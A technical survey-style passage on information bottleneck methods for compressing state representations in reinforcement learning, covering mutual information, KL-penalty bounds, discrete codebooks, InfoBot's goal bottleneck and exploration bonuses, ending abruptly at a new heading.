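# Information bottleneck methods for compressing state representations in reinforcement learning, and the question of bottleneck size

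## State representations, information, and three ways to measure the size of a bottleneck

In reinforcement learning, an agent, typically a program that controls a robot or a game character, learns from rewards which actions to take. Its input usually contains much more information than the task requires, and an information bottleneck is one way to remove the excess. An internal variable, Z, sits between the input and the part of the agent that picks actions. The training objective subtracts a penalty for the information Z carries about the input, which discourages the agent from keeping information that isn't useful. The idea dates from a 1999 paper in information theory. Since 2019, several reinforcement learning methods have used it for exploration, dividing a task among sub-policies, deciding when to read a goal, and removing irrelevant detail. These methods specify how to compress the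 input, but there is much less theory on how large Z has to be.

### States, observations and policies

Researchers usually model the agent's task as a Markov decision process, which Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set out in its standard form. The process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function P(s′|s,a) that gives the probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function R(s,a), and a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the current state and action fix these probabilities, whatever happened earlier. A policy π(a|s) is the agent's rule for choosing actions: it assigns a probability to each action in each state. The return from time t is the discounted sum of rewards:

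Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one. The value V(s) of a state under a policy is the expected return of an agent that starts in s and follows the policy. The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in s and then follows the policy. The agent aims to find a policy with the highest expected return.

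An agent often receives something other than the state. In one task from *DeepMind Control Suite* (2018), a widely used collection of simulated control problems, a two-dimensional cheetah earns reward for running forward. *Off-policy Imitation Learning from Visual Inputs* (2021) lists 18 numbers for the cheetah's state and 6 for its action. By default the suite supplies a short list of features similar to the state, but a user can replace them with camera images. In the 2021 experiments, the agent received three consecutive images, each 84 by 84 pixels in three colours, for a total of 63,504 numbers.

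The pictures are observations, and the 18 numbers are the state. An observation can be thousands of times larger than the state and still leave out part of it, a situation called partial observability. A single still image does not show how fast the legs are moving, so agents often receive several frames at once. The gap between the two sizes varies widely across the suite, where states have 3 to 223 numbers and actions have 1 to 38. *V-Simba* (2026), an agent that learns from camera images, does not train on the state vectors, which serve only to indicate how difficult each task is.

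An agent with a camera therefore needs an encoder, a function (nowadays a neural network) that turns observations into a shorter vector. The policy uses this vector, called the state representation, to choose actions. Echchahed and Castro ask that it have few dimensions but enough information for a policy of limited capacity to become optimal. These two requirements conflict, and we need a measure of information to say how strongly.

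### Entropy, KL divergence and mutual information

The entropy of a variable X is its average uncertainty:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The sum runs over all values x. With base-2 logarithms, entropy is measured in bits and is close to the average number of yes/no questions needed to identify the value. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among eight equally likely colours has 3 bits. Natural logarithms give nats, and 1 nat is about 1.44 bits. The conditional entropy H(X|Z) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Z is known.

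The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one probability distribution P lies from another, Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)]

KL(P‖Q) is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. It is the average number of extra bits per sample needed to encode data from P with a code designed for Q. The order of the distributions matters, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. For example, if P is a fair coin and Q is a coin that lands heads three times in four, KL(P‖Q) is about 0.21 bits and KL(Q‖P) is about 0.19 bits.

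Mutual information combines the two ideas. *The deterministic information bottleneck* (2016) sets out the equivalent forms:

I(X;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|X) = KL(p(x,z)‖p(x)p(z))

The mutual information between X and Z can be written in three ways. The first is the reduction in uncertainty about one variable from knowing the other, which is the same in both directions. The second measures how far the joint distribution of X and Z is from the one they would have if they were independent, so it is zero when they are. The third is the average over inputs x of KL(p(z|x)‖p(z)), which measures how much a particular input shifts the distribution of Z. Reinforcement learning methods mostly penalize information using this third form, but they replace p(z), which is hard to compute, with a simpler reference distribution called the prior.

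### The original objective

*The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) defines the relevant information in a signal X as the information X provides about a second variable, Y. This avoids the need to choose a distortion function, which scores how bad each error is, as rate distortion theory, the existing theory of lossy compression, required. That choice determines which features of the signal matter, and for signals such as speech nobody knows the right function. Y could be the transcript for a speech recogniser or the speaker's name for a system that identifies speakers, so different parts of the same recording are relevant to each. A transcript has orders of magnitude less entropy than the sound wave, so a system that needs only the words can discard most of the information in the recording.

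The bottleneck Z depends on X alone, and it follows that Z cannot contain more information about Y than X does: I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Y). Within that limit, the problem is to find the Z that retains the least information about X while keeping at least a set amount about Y. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, state it in this constrained form and then in the more common form with a trade-off weight β, which amounts to the following:

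maximise I(Z;Y) − βI(Z;X)

Here β is the penalty on each bit of information that Z keeps about X, so a large β means heavy compression. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) uses this form of the objective. Tishby and colleagues instead minimised I(Z;X) − βI(Z;Y), so their β is the reciprocal of this one and a large value means light compression. The two conventions are easy to confuse when comparing published values of β.

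Echchahed and Castro illustrate relevance with a self-driving car, for which traffic lights matter and the colour of buildings does not. Suppose the input X consists of a traffic light, which is red or green with equal probability, and a building, which has one of eight equally likely colours, independent of the light. X then contains 4 bits of information. Let Y be the correct action, stop or go, which the light alone determines.

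| What Z keeps | I(Z;X) | I(Z;Y) | Objective | Objective at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light and colour | 4 bits | 1 bit | 1 − 4β | 0.6 |
| Light only | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 − β | 0.9 |
| Colour only | 3 bits | 0 bits | −3β | −0.3 |
| Nothing | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 | 0 |

For any β between 0 and 1, keeping the light and dropping the colour gives the highest score. At β = 0 there is no penalty on information, so the first two rows score the same. Above β = 1 the best Z is empty. This holds for every problem of this kind, because Z never has more information about Y than about X, so the penalty for keeping any information is larger than the gain. Reinforcement learning usually has no labelled Y, so most methods maximise expected return instead of information about Y, and penalise information about some chosen input. They differ mainly in which input they choose.

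### Width, rate and code count

The "size" of a bottleneck can mean any of three quantities. Width is the number of coordinates in Z. Rate is the mutual information I(X;Z), the average amount of information Z carries about the input X. Code count, for a discrete bottleneck, is the number of distinct values Z can take.

A bottleneck's width and rate can vary independently. Alemi and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits with a bottleneck of 256 coordinates, to which the encoder added random noise, and varied only β. The classifier did best with β between 0.001 and 0.01, where their estimate of the rate (an upper bound) was on the order of 10 to 100 bits. Its lowest error was 1.13 per cent, compared with 1.38 per cent for an ordinary network. The error climbed steeply once β rose above about 0.01, by which point the rate had fallen below log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, the minimum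 needed to distinguish ten digits. A version with two coordinates classified less well but responded to β in much the same way.

Conversely, a very narrow layer can have an unlimited rate. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy explain that if the input is continuous, the network adds no noise, and its activation functions are smooth and strictly increasing, then I(X;Z) is infinite at every hidden layer for almost all settings of the weights. The network can store the input in arbitrarily fine variations of a few numbers, just as a single decimal with enough digits could hold a whole book. If the input is one of n equally likely training examples, I(X;Z) is log n at every layer, regardless of width. Computers round numbers, so the rate is never actually infinite, but width still places no useful limit on it unless noise or coarse rounding restricts the precision of each coordinate. This is one reason bottleneck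 methods use a random encoder.

Code count differs from width because the same set of codes can be written with different numbers of values. *Discrete Codebook World Models for Continuous Control* (Scannell, Nakhaei and colleagues, 2025) compares ways to write a choice among three categories. A label takes one number, a codebook vector takes two, and one-hot form takes three, with a 1 marking the chosen category and 0 elsewhere. In each case the code count is three and the rate is at most log₂ 3, about 1.6 bits. The paper's agent uses 15 codes for each latent dimension, each code combining a number with five levels and another with three.

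The number of codes limits the rate, since a variable with N values cannot carry more than log₂ N bits, but the actual rate may be well below that limit. *Decoupled Residual Quantization for Robust Semantic IDs in Recommendation* (2026) compares encoders with room for 4,096 codes, or 12 bits. One of them used only 512 codes at its first level. Its perplexity, which is the number of equally likely codes that would have the same entropy, was about 481, or 8.9 bits. Another used all 4,096 codes and reached a perplexity of 3,872, or 11.9 bits. Randomness can also make the rate lower than the entropy. If Z records the traffic light together with a coin toss, it has four values and 2 bits of entropy, but its rate is 1 bit because the toss carries no information about the input. Tishby and colleagues also distinguish rate from the entropy of the codebook, and note that the entropy is normally not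 the quantity to minimise.

DreamerV2, an agent that learns to play Atari video games inside a learned model of the game, illustrates all three measures. Google Research's *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* describes an encoder that turns each image into 32 variables with 32 classes each. The width is 1,024 in one-hot form. The code count is 32³², or 2¹⁶⁰, so the rate is at most 160 bits per image and could be far less.

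Theoretical work on reinforcement learning often counts codes but calls them abstract states. A state abstraction maps several states to one abstract state. Abel's thesis, *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), studies how many abstract states an agent needs to make decisions similar to an expert's. That number would not by itself determine how many coordinates a neural network needs.

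### The question of width

*Geometry of Neural Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces* (Tiwari, Gottesman and Konidaris, 2025) raises the question about coordinates. Its main result bounds the dimension of the set of states that an agent attains. In an appendix on related work, Tiwari and colleagues group four bottleneck methods, three by Goyal and colleagues and one by Islam and colleagues, by whether the auxiliary objective concerns exploration, hierarchical decision making, predicting the goal, or relevance to the dynamics of the task. They regard the methods as practical but write that they "do not provide a theoretical limit on the dimension of the bottleneck", where "dimension" means width. They make this remark in a single sentence that contrasts the four methods with their own approach, and they do not argue that such a limit is impossible.

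The agent loses return if the bottleneck is too narrow to hold everything the best action depends on. If the bottleneck is wider than necessary, it has room for noise, such as the colour of the buildings, which can slow learning.

The evidence is stronger for the first danger than for the second. *Learning in Low-Dimensional Subspaces* (Todorov and Sabatelli, 2026) tested a fixed linear projection of varying width after the encoder, with no penalty on information. On small control tasks, an agent with a width of 2 matched the unrestricted one, while a width of 1 clearly degraded performance or caused failure. On Atari games and simulated robots, learning failed below a small threshold that depended on the task, then recovered and levelled off as the width increased. Extra width did no measurable harm as long as the projection stayed fixed. When the projection was learned, performance at the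 larger width could collapse entirely on the Atari game Phoenix, but it held up on a simulated humanoid.

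## How an information limit is computed and trained

A designer fixes the width of a bottleneck before training starts. The rate is harder to control, because it depends on the inputs the agent meets and on an encoder that changes throughout training. Computing it exactly requires p(z), the overall distribution of Z, which mixes the encoder's outputs for every possible input:

p(z) = Σ p(x) p(z|x)

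This sum is intractable when x ranges over camera images, so most bottleneck methods in reinforcement learning replace it with a prior q(z), as Alemi and colleagues did for classifiers.

### From input to penalty

The encoder reads an input x and outputs two numbers for each coordinate of Z, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, so a bottleneck of 256 coordinates needs 512 outputs. The program then draws a random number ε from a unit Gaussian (mean 0, standard deviation 1) for each coordinate and computes

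z = μ + σε

The decoder receives only the resulting z. It outputs a probability for each class in a classifier, or for each action in a reinforcement learning agent. The penalty measures how far the encoder's distribution for this input is from the prior, usually a unit Gaussian in every coordinate. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to do well on the task while keeping β times the penalty small.

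Writing z as μ + σε is the reparameterisation trick, from Kingma and Welling's *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013). Training requires calculating how the output would change if μ or σ changed slightly, and backpropagation can't do this through a direct random draw of z. When ε is drawn separately, z changes by the same amount as μ, and by ε times any change in σ, so the gradient can pass from the decoder back to the encoder.

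For Gaussians the penalty has an exact formula, which Muñoz and Ramele (2026), in *KL Divergence Between Gaussians*, derive step by step. Against a unit Gaussian, one coordinate costs

½(σ² + μ² − 1 − ln σ²) nats

With μ = 1 and σ = 0.5 this is ½(0.25 + 1 − 1 + 1.386), or 0.82 nats, which is 1.18 bits.

| Mean μ | Standard deviation σ | Cost in nats | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
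| 0 | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 2.31 | 3.33 |

The penalty grows as the mean moves away from 0 or the standard deviation σ falls below 1. If β is zero, the penalty has no effect on training, and Alemi and colleagues found that σ then shrinks towards zero and the network becomes nearly deterministic. When the noise in each coordinate is independent, the total penalty is the sum of the penalties for each coordinate. A coordinate that stays at mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every input adds nothing to this sum, which is one reason the penalty does not determine the bottleneck's width.

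### Why the penalty is an upper bound

To see how the penalty relates to the true rate, multiply and divide by p(z) inside the logarithm:

average KL(p(z|x)‖q(z)) = average log [p(z|x)/p(z)] + average log [p(z)/q(z)]

The first term on the right is the rate, and the second is another KL divergence:

average KL(p(z|x)‖q(z)) = I(X;Z) + KL(p(z)‖q(z))

The penalty exceeds the rate by KL(p(z)‖q(z)), which is never negative, so the penalty is an upper bound on the rate. The two are equal when q(z) equals p(z). *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) traces this bound to work by Barber and Agakov in 2003. *Escaping Local Views* (2026), a paper on teams of cooperating agents, concludes that the penalty both limits the rate and pulls the overall distribution of Z towards the prior q(z).

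With a fixed unit Gaussian prior, the looseness of the bound depends on the encoder. Suppose a traffic light is red or green with equal probability, and the encoder outputs a Gaussian with mean 1 for red and −1 for green, each with standard deviation 0.5. The penalty is 1.18 bits for either colour, although the light contains only 1 bit of information. The true rate is about 0.91 bits, slightly below 1 because the two Gaussians overlap. The other 0.27 bits come from the mismatch between the encoder's overall output distribution, which has two peaks, and the single-peaked prior.

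The mismatch can be much larger. An encoder that outputs mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 for every input has a rate of zero, but the penalty is 1.18 bits. With a mean of 10, the penalty would be over 70 bits. Training tends to remove this kind of mismatch, because the encoder can shift its outputs back to the prior without the decoder losing any information. The two-peaked mismatch remains as long as the task needs the two colours kept apart.

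Some methods learn q(z) along with the rest of the network to narrow the gap. Poole and colleagues also describe a version that replaces the separate prior with a mixture of the encoder's distributions for the other inputs in the training batch. Including the input's own distribution in the mixture gives a lower bound on the rate, so the rate lies between the two bounds. With K inputs in the batch, however, the lower bound cannot exceed log K.

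Another approach trains a second network, called a critic, to distinguish matching pairs of x and z from shuffled ones, and estimates the rate from its scores. *DyGRO-VLA* (2026), a method for robot models that take images and instructions and output actions, uses such an estimate as its penalty. This is a weaker basis for a limit because, for any fixed critic, the underlying formula gives a lower bound, so a poor critic can give a small estimate when the true rate is large. Poole and colleagues show that the usual estimate from samples is not guaranteed to be an upper or a lower bound. The Gaussian penalty may overestimate the rate, but its average over inputs never falls below it.

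### Pricing one input and leaving another free

Reinforcement learning methods often want to limit only part of the input. An agent in a maze may use its current state S freely, while the designer wants it to depend as little as possible on the goal G. The quantity to limit is then I(Z;G|S), the information Z carries about the goal beyond what the state already gives. The same argument applies within each state:

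I(Z;G|S) = average KL(p(z|s,g)‖p(z|s)) ≤ average KL(p(z|s,g)‖q(z|s))

The averages are over the state-goal pairs the agent encounters. Goyal, Bengio and colleagues (2020), in *The Variational Bandwidth Bottleneck*, simplify further by using one prior q(z) for all states. They argue that Z doesn't need to encode the state because the decoder receives it directly. The bound still holds, but it is looser if the encoder copies information about the state into Z, because the agent is then penalized for information unrelated to the goal.

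The derivation also assumes that the goal and the state are independent. This is seldom true of a competent agent, because it spends its time in states near its goal. The assumption is unnecessary, because any reference distribution gives an upper bound on the information as long as the average is over the goal-state pairs that actually occur.

A limit on Z is useful because it also limits the action. The decoder sees only the state and Z, so the action cannot depend on the goal except through Z. By the data-processing inequality, which states that processing a variable cannot add information to it,

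I(A;G|S) ≤ I(Z;G|S)

The reverse does not hold, because Z can carry more information about the goal than the action depends on. Suppose the goal is one of four equally likely rooms and Z records which one. At a junction with two of the rooms on the left and two on the right, the correct turn depends on 1 bit about the goal, but Z carries 2 bits and the penalty is at least 2 bits. During training, the penalty therefore favors a Z that records only "left" or "right" there.

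### How the penalty enters training

In a classifier, the information penalty affects only the network's weights. In reinforcement learning, the agent's actions also determine its next inputs, so the agent can reduce its average penalty in two ways, each with its own term in the gradient: using less information in its current state, or going to states where it needs less.

Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, worked out both parts for a game in which one agent, Alice, knows the goal and another, Bob, has to infer it from her behaviour. Their method applies the penalty to Alice's actions directly, without a bottleneck variable. The part that concerns future states looks as if it needs a model of the environment, since it depends on how a change in policy alters the states visited. Strouse and colleagues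 avoid this with the argument behind the ordinary policy gradient, which needs only sampled episodes. Goyal, Islam and colleagues (2019), in *InfoBot*, apply the result to an agent with a bottleneck on its goal. With β positive and information discouraged, the update at time t is

R̃ₜ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ,gₜ) − β ∇KL(p(z|sₜ,gₜ)‖q(z|sₜ))

Here R̃ₜ is the discounted sum, from time t onwards, of a modified reward:

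r̃ₜ = rₜ − β KL(p(z|sₜ,gₜ)‖q(z|sₜ))

The term with R̃ₜ makes actions more likely when high reward and low information use follow them. Suppose β is 0.1 and reading the goal uses 0.82 nats per step. An agent that reads it at each of ten steps and then receives a reward of 1 has a return of about 0.18 after the information penalty, ignoring discounting. An agent that reads it once, at a junction, has a return of about 0.92. The update therefore favours routes on which the agent seldom needs to read the goal.

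The other term acts on the encoder in the current state. For the coordinate with μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, the slope of the penalty is μ = 1 with respect to the mean and σ − 1/σ = −1.5 with respect to the standard deviation. Each gradient step on the penalty therefore lowers the mean and raises the noise, and the coordinate keeps its information only if the gradient from the reward is strong enough to offset this. Strouse and colleagues note that Distral, an earlier method for sharing skills between tasks, changes the reward in a similar way but omits this direct term.

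Two formulas in the InfoBot paper are printed with the wrong direction. Equation 3 has I(Z;G|S) greater than or equal to the expression with q, but the sign should be "less than or equal to". The derivation subtracts the average of log p(z|s), and replacing p with q can only lower that average, which can only raise the result. The paper's appendix gives the inequality correctly, and the training objective that follows from it also has the correct direction.

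The modified reward after equation 5 is printed as rₜ plus β times the KL divergence. With β positive, as the paper defines it, this would pay the agent for using goal information, which contradicts the objective two lines earlier. It also contradicts the paper's explanation that the update favours a "low need for encoding goal information". The plus sign probably comes from Strouse and colleagues, whose objective adds β times the information and uses a negative β when Alice should hide the goal, so a plus is correct there. The same equation 5 also lacks the gradient symbol before log π. (InfoBot does add a KL term to the reward in a later phase, deliberately, as a bonus for exploration.)

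### Bottlenecks made of codes

A discrete bottleneck can limit the rate without any penalty. The most common design, vector quantisation, comes from *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu, 2017). The network stores a codebook of K vectors. The encoder outputs a vector, and the decoder receives the nearest codebook entry instead. The decoder's input is always one of K entries, so Z carries at most log₂ K bits, whatever the length of the vectors.

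The penalty formula gives the same answer. The encoder always picks one code with certainty, so the KL divergence from a uniform prior is log K for every input. Because this constant has no gradient, van den Oord and colleagues drop it from training. By the identity above, log K equals the true rate, which here is the entropy of the codes, plus a gap that measures how far the codes are from being used equally often.

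With 512 codes, the limit is 9 bits per code. In one experiment, van den Oord and colleagues compressed each 84-by-84-pixel colour frame from a simulated 3D environment into three such codes, or 27 bits. The reconstructions kept the layout of the room and the nearby walls, but the decoder had to fill in the fine texture.

Choosing the nearest codebook entry gives no useful gradient because the choice changes in jumps, so training usually copies the gradient at the decoder's input directly to the encoder's output. *Variable-rate discrete representation learning* (2021) notes that this gives biased gradients but works well. Two further loss terms move the codebook entries towards the encoder's outputs and keep the outputs close to their entries. Van den Oord and colleagues call the weight on the last term β, and their results barely changed as they varied it from 0.1 to 2. This β is unrelated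 to the weight on information in a bottleneck objective.

Several small codebooks can replace a large one. If the program splits the encoder's output into G parts and quantises each with its own L codes, there are L to the power G combinations and the limits add up to G log₂ L bits. Eight parts with 16 codes each allow 32 bits, or about 4.3 billion combinations, from 128 stored vectors. *Representation Learning in Deep RL via Discrete Information Bottleneck* (Islam, Zang and colleagues, 2022) uses this factorised form and puts a Gaussian bottleneck in front of it, so that the agent can use fewer bits than the codebooks allow. Penalising the entropy of the codes, as in the deterministic information bottleneck, can also keep the number of bits below the limit. *Variational Information Bottleneck on Vector Quantized Autoencoders* (2018) builds on that method.

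### Reward in place of a target

Goyal and colleagues acknowledge in the InfoBot paper that their method does not correspond exactly to the original information bottleneck method, because their agent maximises reward rather than information about a target Y. They add that the match would be exact for imitation learning, with the correct action as Y. *DyGRO-VLA* uses the action as its target.

Replacing Y with reward changes what β means. In the original objective both terms measure information, and the best Z carries no information once β exceeds 1. In reinforcement learning β converts nats into units of reward, so there is no universal threshold. Doubling every reward in a game has the same effect on the best policy as halving β, and a β that works in one task may be useless in another. The distribution of inputs also shifts as the policy improves, so the same encoder can have a different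 rate later in training.

Some methods supply a substitute for Y. *JEDI* (2026), an agent that learns a model of its environment, treats the representation of a later observation as the target, although its loss is only part of a full bottleneck objective. Pei and Hou (2019), in *Learning Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, use the return. They assume that, given Z, the probability of a return R falls off as exp(−α(R − V(Z))²), where V(Z) is the agent's value estimate and α a constant. Maximising the information about R then amounts to reducing the squared error of the value estimate, which actor-critic algorithms, the family that trains a policy and a value estimate together, already do. Adding the usual policy term gives

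maximise E[J(Z)] − βI(X;Z)

where J is the ordinary training objective of the algorithm.

Pei and Hou do not restrict the encoder to a Gaussian. For each state they draw 32 samples of Z and use Stein variational gradient descent, which moves the samples towards values with a high J while a repulsion between them keeps them spread out. With β at 0.001, their version of the actor-critic algorithm A2C learned faster than the original in nearly all of five Atari games. It also beat a control that had the same random encoder but no penalty. A version with a Gaussian prior did worse on Space Invaders. The method did worse than plain A2C on Ms. Pac-Man, and Pei and Hou suspect that the agent discarded information it needed.

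These results are probably a weak test of an information limit, because Pei and Hou fit a separate Gaussian prior to each state's 32 samples, while the upper bound requires a single prior for all inputs. With a separate prior for each state, the penalty can be almost zero even when Z identifies the state perfectly. Their other prior, which is uniform, gives a valid bound only if Z stays inside a fixed region. They also considered using a critic network to penalise the rate directly, and report that this "did not work at all". Early in training, reward was hard to obtain and information was easy to remove, so the updates drove the rate to zero.

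Their near-optimality theorem concerns the exact objective. Let J* be the highest value of J without a penalty and I* the rate of the representation that reaches it, and let Jʳ and Iʳ be the corresponding values at the optimum with the penalty. Then

0 ≤ J* − Jʳ ≤ β(I* − Iʳ)

The penalised optimum maximises J − βI, so Jʳ − βIʳ ≥ J* − βI*, and rearranging gives the right-hand inequality. The left-hand inequality holds because J* is the maximum of J. Compression therefore lowers J by at most β for each nat it removes. At β = 0.001, removing 20 nats lowers J by at most 0.02.

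Pei and Hou state the result as a guarantee that the policy is near-optimal if I* and Iʳ are close, but they assume that the two are close and do not prove it. I* can be infinite in a network without noise, as the earlier results on deterministic networks imply, and the bound then guarantees nothing. The bound can still be useful because the inequality holds for every representation that reaches J*, including the one with the lowest rate. If some optimal representation needs only a few nats, the loss is small.

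For an actor-critic algorithm, J combines a policy term, the squared error of the value estimate and a bonus for random behaviour, so a small decrease in J does not guarantee a small decrease in return. Pei and Hou extend the theorem to the case where J is the value of the policy itself, so the guarantee then applies to return. In both cases the theorem compares exact optima, which gradient training may not find. The theorem does not include the width of Z. Both optima belong to networks of the same width, so if Z has too few coordinates for the task, J* is already low, and the theorem guarantees only that a small penalty will not make it much lower.

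## Bottlenecks that guide exploration

The KL term that penalizes an agent for using information can also serve as a reward, which helps when the task itself provides very little. For example, in a large maze with a reward only at the exit, an agent moving at random almost never reaches the exit, so it has almost nothing to learn from. The usual remedy is an exploration bonus, an additional reward for visiting certain states. Three methods compute this bonus with an information bottleneck. InfoBot (2019) compresses the goal, Curiosity-Bottleneck (2019) compresses the observation, and Dynamic Bottleneck (2021) compresses the observation and the action together.

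### Default behaviour and decision states

InfoBot trains one agent on many goals. At the start of each episode the program draws a goal G, such as a location to reach, and gives it to the agent. Goyal and colleagues maximise

E[r] − βI(A;G|S)

where E[r] is the expected reward. The information term is the average of KL(π(a|s,g)‖π₀(a|s)) over the states and goals the agent meets, with

π₀(a|s) = Σ p(g) π(a|s,g)

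This π₀ is the default policy, which averages over goals to describe what the agent would do in state s if it did not know the goal. The agent never follows π₀, but training penalises it whenever the goal moves its behaviour away from π₀. In practice, the penalty is the variational upper bound on I(Z;G|S), with a unit Gaussian as the prior.

Goyal and colleagues call a state where the agent departs from its default a decision state. Their example is a T-shaped maze. The agent starts at the foot of the stem, and the goal is at the end of the left or right arm. In the stem, the best action is to go up for either goal, so the policy equals the default and the KL divergence is zero. At the junction, the agent turns left for one goal and right for the other. If the two goals are equally likely, the default there is an even split and the divergence is 1 bit. The total divergence over an episode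 is therefore 1 bit, however long the stem is.

In training, an agent in the left arm normally has the left goal, so the encoder can output the prior there without losing reward. The formula for π₀, however, averages over all goals, and an agent with the right-hand goal would turn round if placed in the left arm. By that formula, the arms could require as much goal information as the junction.

Earlier work on hierarchical reinforcement learning looked for "bottleneck states" to use as subgoals. These are states that many rewarding routes pass through, or that separate one region from another. The term is unrelated to information bottlenecks. In the T-maze, every corridor cell fits this definition, so it doesn't help pick out a subgoal. Only the junction is a decision state, and Goyal and colleagues argue that decision states therefore make better subgoals. They credit the link between goal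 information and decision states to van Dijk and Polani, who in 2011 used such states as subgoals for separate skills. InfoBot instead uses them for an exploration bonus.

### From penalty to bonus

Training has two phases. In the first, the agent learns a set of tasks under the penalty. The program then freezes the encoder and the prior and discards the decoder. In the second phase a new policy learns new tasks with the reward

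rₜ = rₑ(t) + [β/√c(sₜ)] KL(p(z|sₜ,gₜ)‖q(z|sₜ))

Here rₑ is the reward from the environment and c(s) is the visit count for state s, which starts at 1. If β is 0.1 and the encoder uses 0.69 nats (1 bit) at a junction, the bonus is 0.069 when the count is 1 and 0.0069 when it reaches 100. A corridor cell where the encoder uses no information never gives a bonus. Dividing by the square root of the count stops the new agent from circling a junction for the bonus alone.

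The KL term is a penalty in the first phase and a reward in the second. The penalty has to come first because without it nothing trains the encoder to ignore the goal in corridors, and the KL term would not single out junctions. In the first phase, the agent reads the goal at every step and is penalised for how much goal information reaches Z, whereas some later methods skip reading the goal.

### Tests in mazes

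Goyal and colleagues ran most of their tests in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. In the MultiRoom tasks, the agent must open doors and pass through a chain of rooms to reach a green square in the last one. It sees only the 3 by 3 area around it, receives its relative distance to the goal as G, and gets a reward only when it arrives.

The simplest test used the first phase alone. The agents trained on mazes of two rooms and then faced mazes of 10 or 12 rooms without further training. On 10 small rooms, the agent with the bottleneck solved nearly every maze, while an ordinary A2C agent with the same goal input solved fewer than half. The advantage also held in larger rooms. In the FindObj tasks, the agent starts in the middle of nine connected rooms and has to find an object in one of the outer ones. Agents trained on rooms of size 5 then had this success rate on larger rooms:

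| Agent | Size 7 | Size 10 |
|---|---|---|
| A2C with goal | 56% | 36% |
| InfoBot, β = 0 | 44% | 24% |
| InfoBot | 81% | 61% |

The middle row is the important control. With β at zero, the network still has an encoder, Z and a decoder but no penalty for using goal information, and it did worse than the ordinary agent. The penalty therefore accounts for a gain of 37 percentage points at both sizes. The agents' behaviour suggests why. In MultiRoom the penalised agent learned to follow walls, and in FindObj it went straight from doorway to doorway. Both habits need little information about where the goal is and work in mazes of any size.

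For the second phase, Goyal and colleagues trained the encoder on two-room mazes, then froze it and used its bonus to train new agents on longer mazes. They compared it with three bonuses that use no earlier experience. The count-based bonus used the same formula without the KL term. VIME rewards the agent for reducing its uncertainty about how the environment works, and curiosity rewards it for transitions the agent predicts badly.

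| Exploration method | 3 rooms | 5 rooms |
|---|---|---|
| None (A2C with goal) | 0% | 0% |
| VIME | 54% | 0% |
| Count-based | 95% | 0% |
| Curiosity | 95% | 54% |
| InfoBot | 90% | 85% |

Counting and curiosity did slightly better than InfoBot in mazes with three rooms, but InfoBot did far better in mazes with five. InfoBot had an advantage because its encoder had already trained on related mazes. The method is meant to transfer what it learns from related tasks, so the comparison is a fair test of transfer. It doesn't show that goal information is a better exploration signal for an agent that has no related tasks to train on.

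The margins also probably overstate InfoBot's advantage somewhat, because Goyal and colleagues tried five values of β in each grid world and plotted the best. On simulated robots, they tried three values for InfoBot and did no search for the baseline.

Results were similar in a second maze, a simplified Pac-Man. After training on 6 by 6 mazes, InfoBot reached the goal in 64 per cent of 11 by 11 mazes. Curiosity reached it in 47 per cent, a hierarchical method called Feudal RL in 37 per cent, and the count-based bonus in 7 per cent, all averaged over three random seeds. InfoBot also outperformed standard algorithms on simulated robots and four Atari games. These tasks have no explicit goal, so the program used states with a high estimated value as goals. On the robots, using low-value states instead, or setting β to zero, removed much of the gain.

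*A Theoretical Analysis of Information Bottlenecks for Zero-Shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines when compression should help policies transfer to new tasks without fine-tuning, which Goyal and colleagues did not prove. It proposes a measure of task transferability that does not depend on the encoder and combines the difference between the tasks' action distributions with distances between their dynamics and rewards.

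### Why random noise fools novelty bonuses

InfoBot rewards an agent for reaching places where different goals call for different actions. Most other exploration bonuses reward novelty, and they have trouble with randomness. *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018) illustrates this with a television. An agent rewarded for surprise cannot predict what each new channel will show, so if it has a remote control, it can collect reward indefinitely by changing channels and has no reason to leave the room. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

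The common bonuses fail in slightly different ways:

- A count-based bonus pays about 1/√N for the Nth visit to a state. If random pixels make every image different, each image counts as new and N never grows.
- A curiosity bonus pays for prediction error. The error on a learnable transition falls with practice, while the error on random pixels stays high.
- An entropy bonus pays for visiting a wide spread of states, and noise widens the spread without any movement by the agent.

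A noise source can distract an agent even if it produces only a few distinct observations. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) describes an environment with four possible observations, where the agent can inspect an alarm or keep a random display running. The agent learns something only by inspecting the alarm, but inspection produces at most two nonzero observations. The display produces more, so a count-based bonus favours it over a long enough horizon. T visits spread evenly over k observations earn a total bonus of about 2√(kT), so 10,000 visits earn about 200 on one observation and about 400 on four. A prediction bonus also favours the display, even when the agent knows exactly how random it is.

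If an information bottleneck keeps noise out of the representation Z, an exploration bonus that depends only on Z will be the same for two images that differ only in their noise. The designer still has to choose a target that determines what the encoder retains.

### Keeping what predicts value

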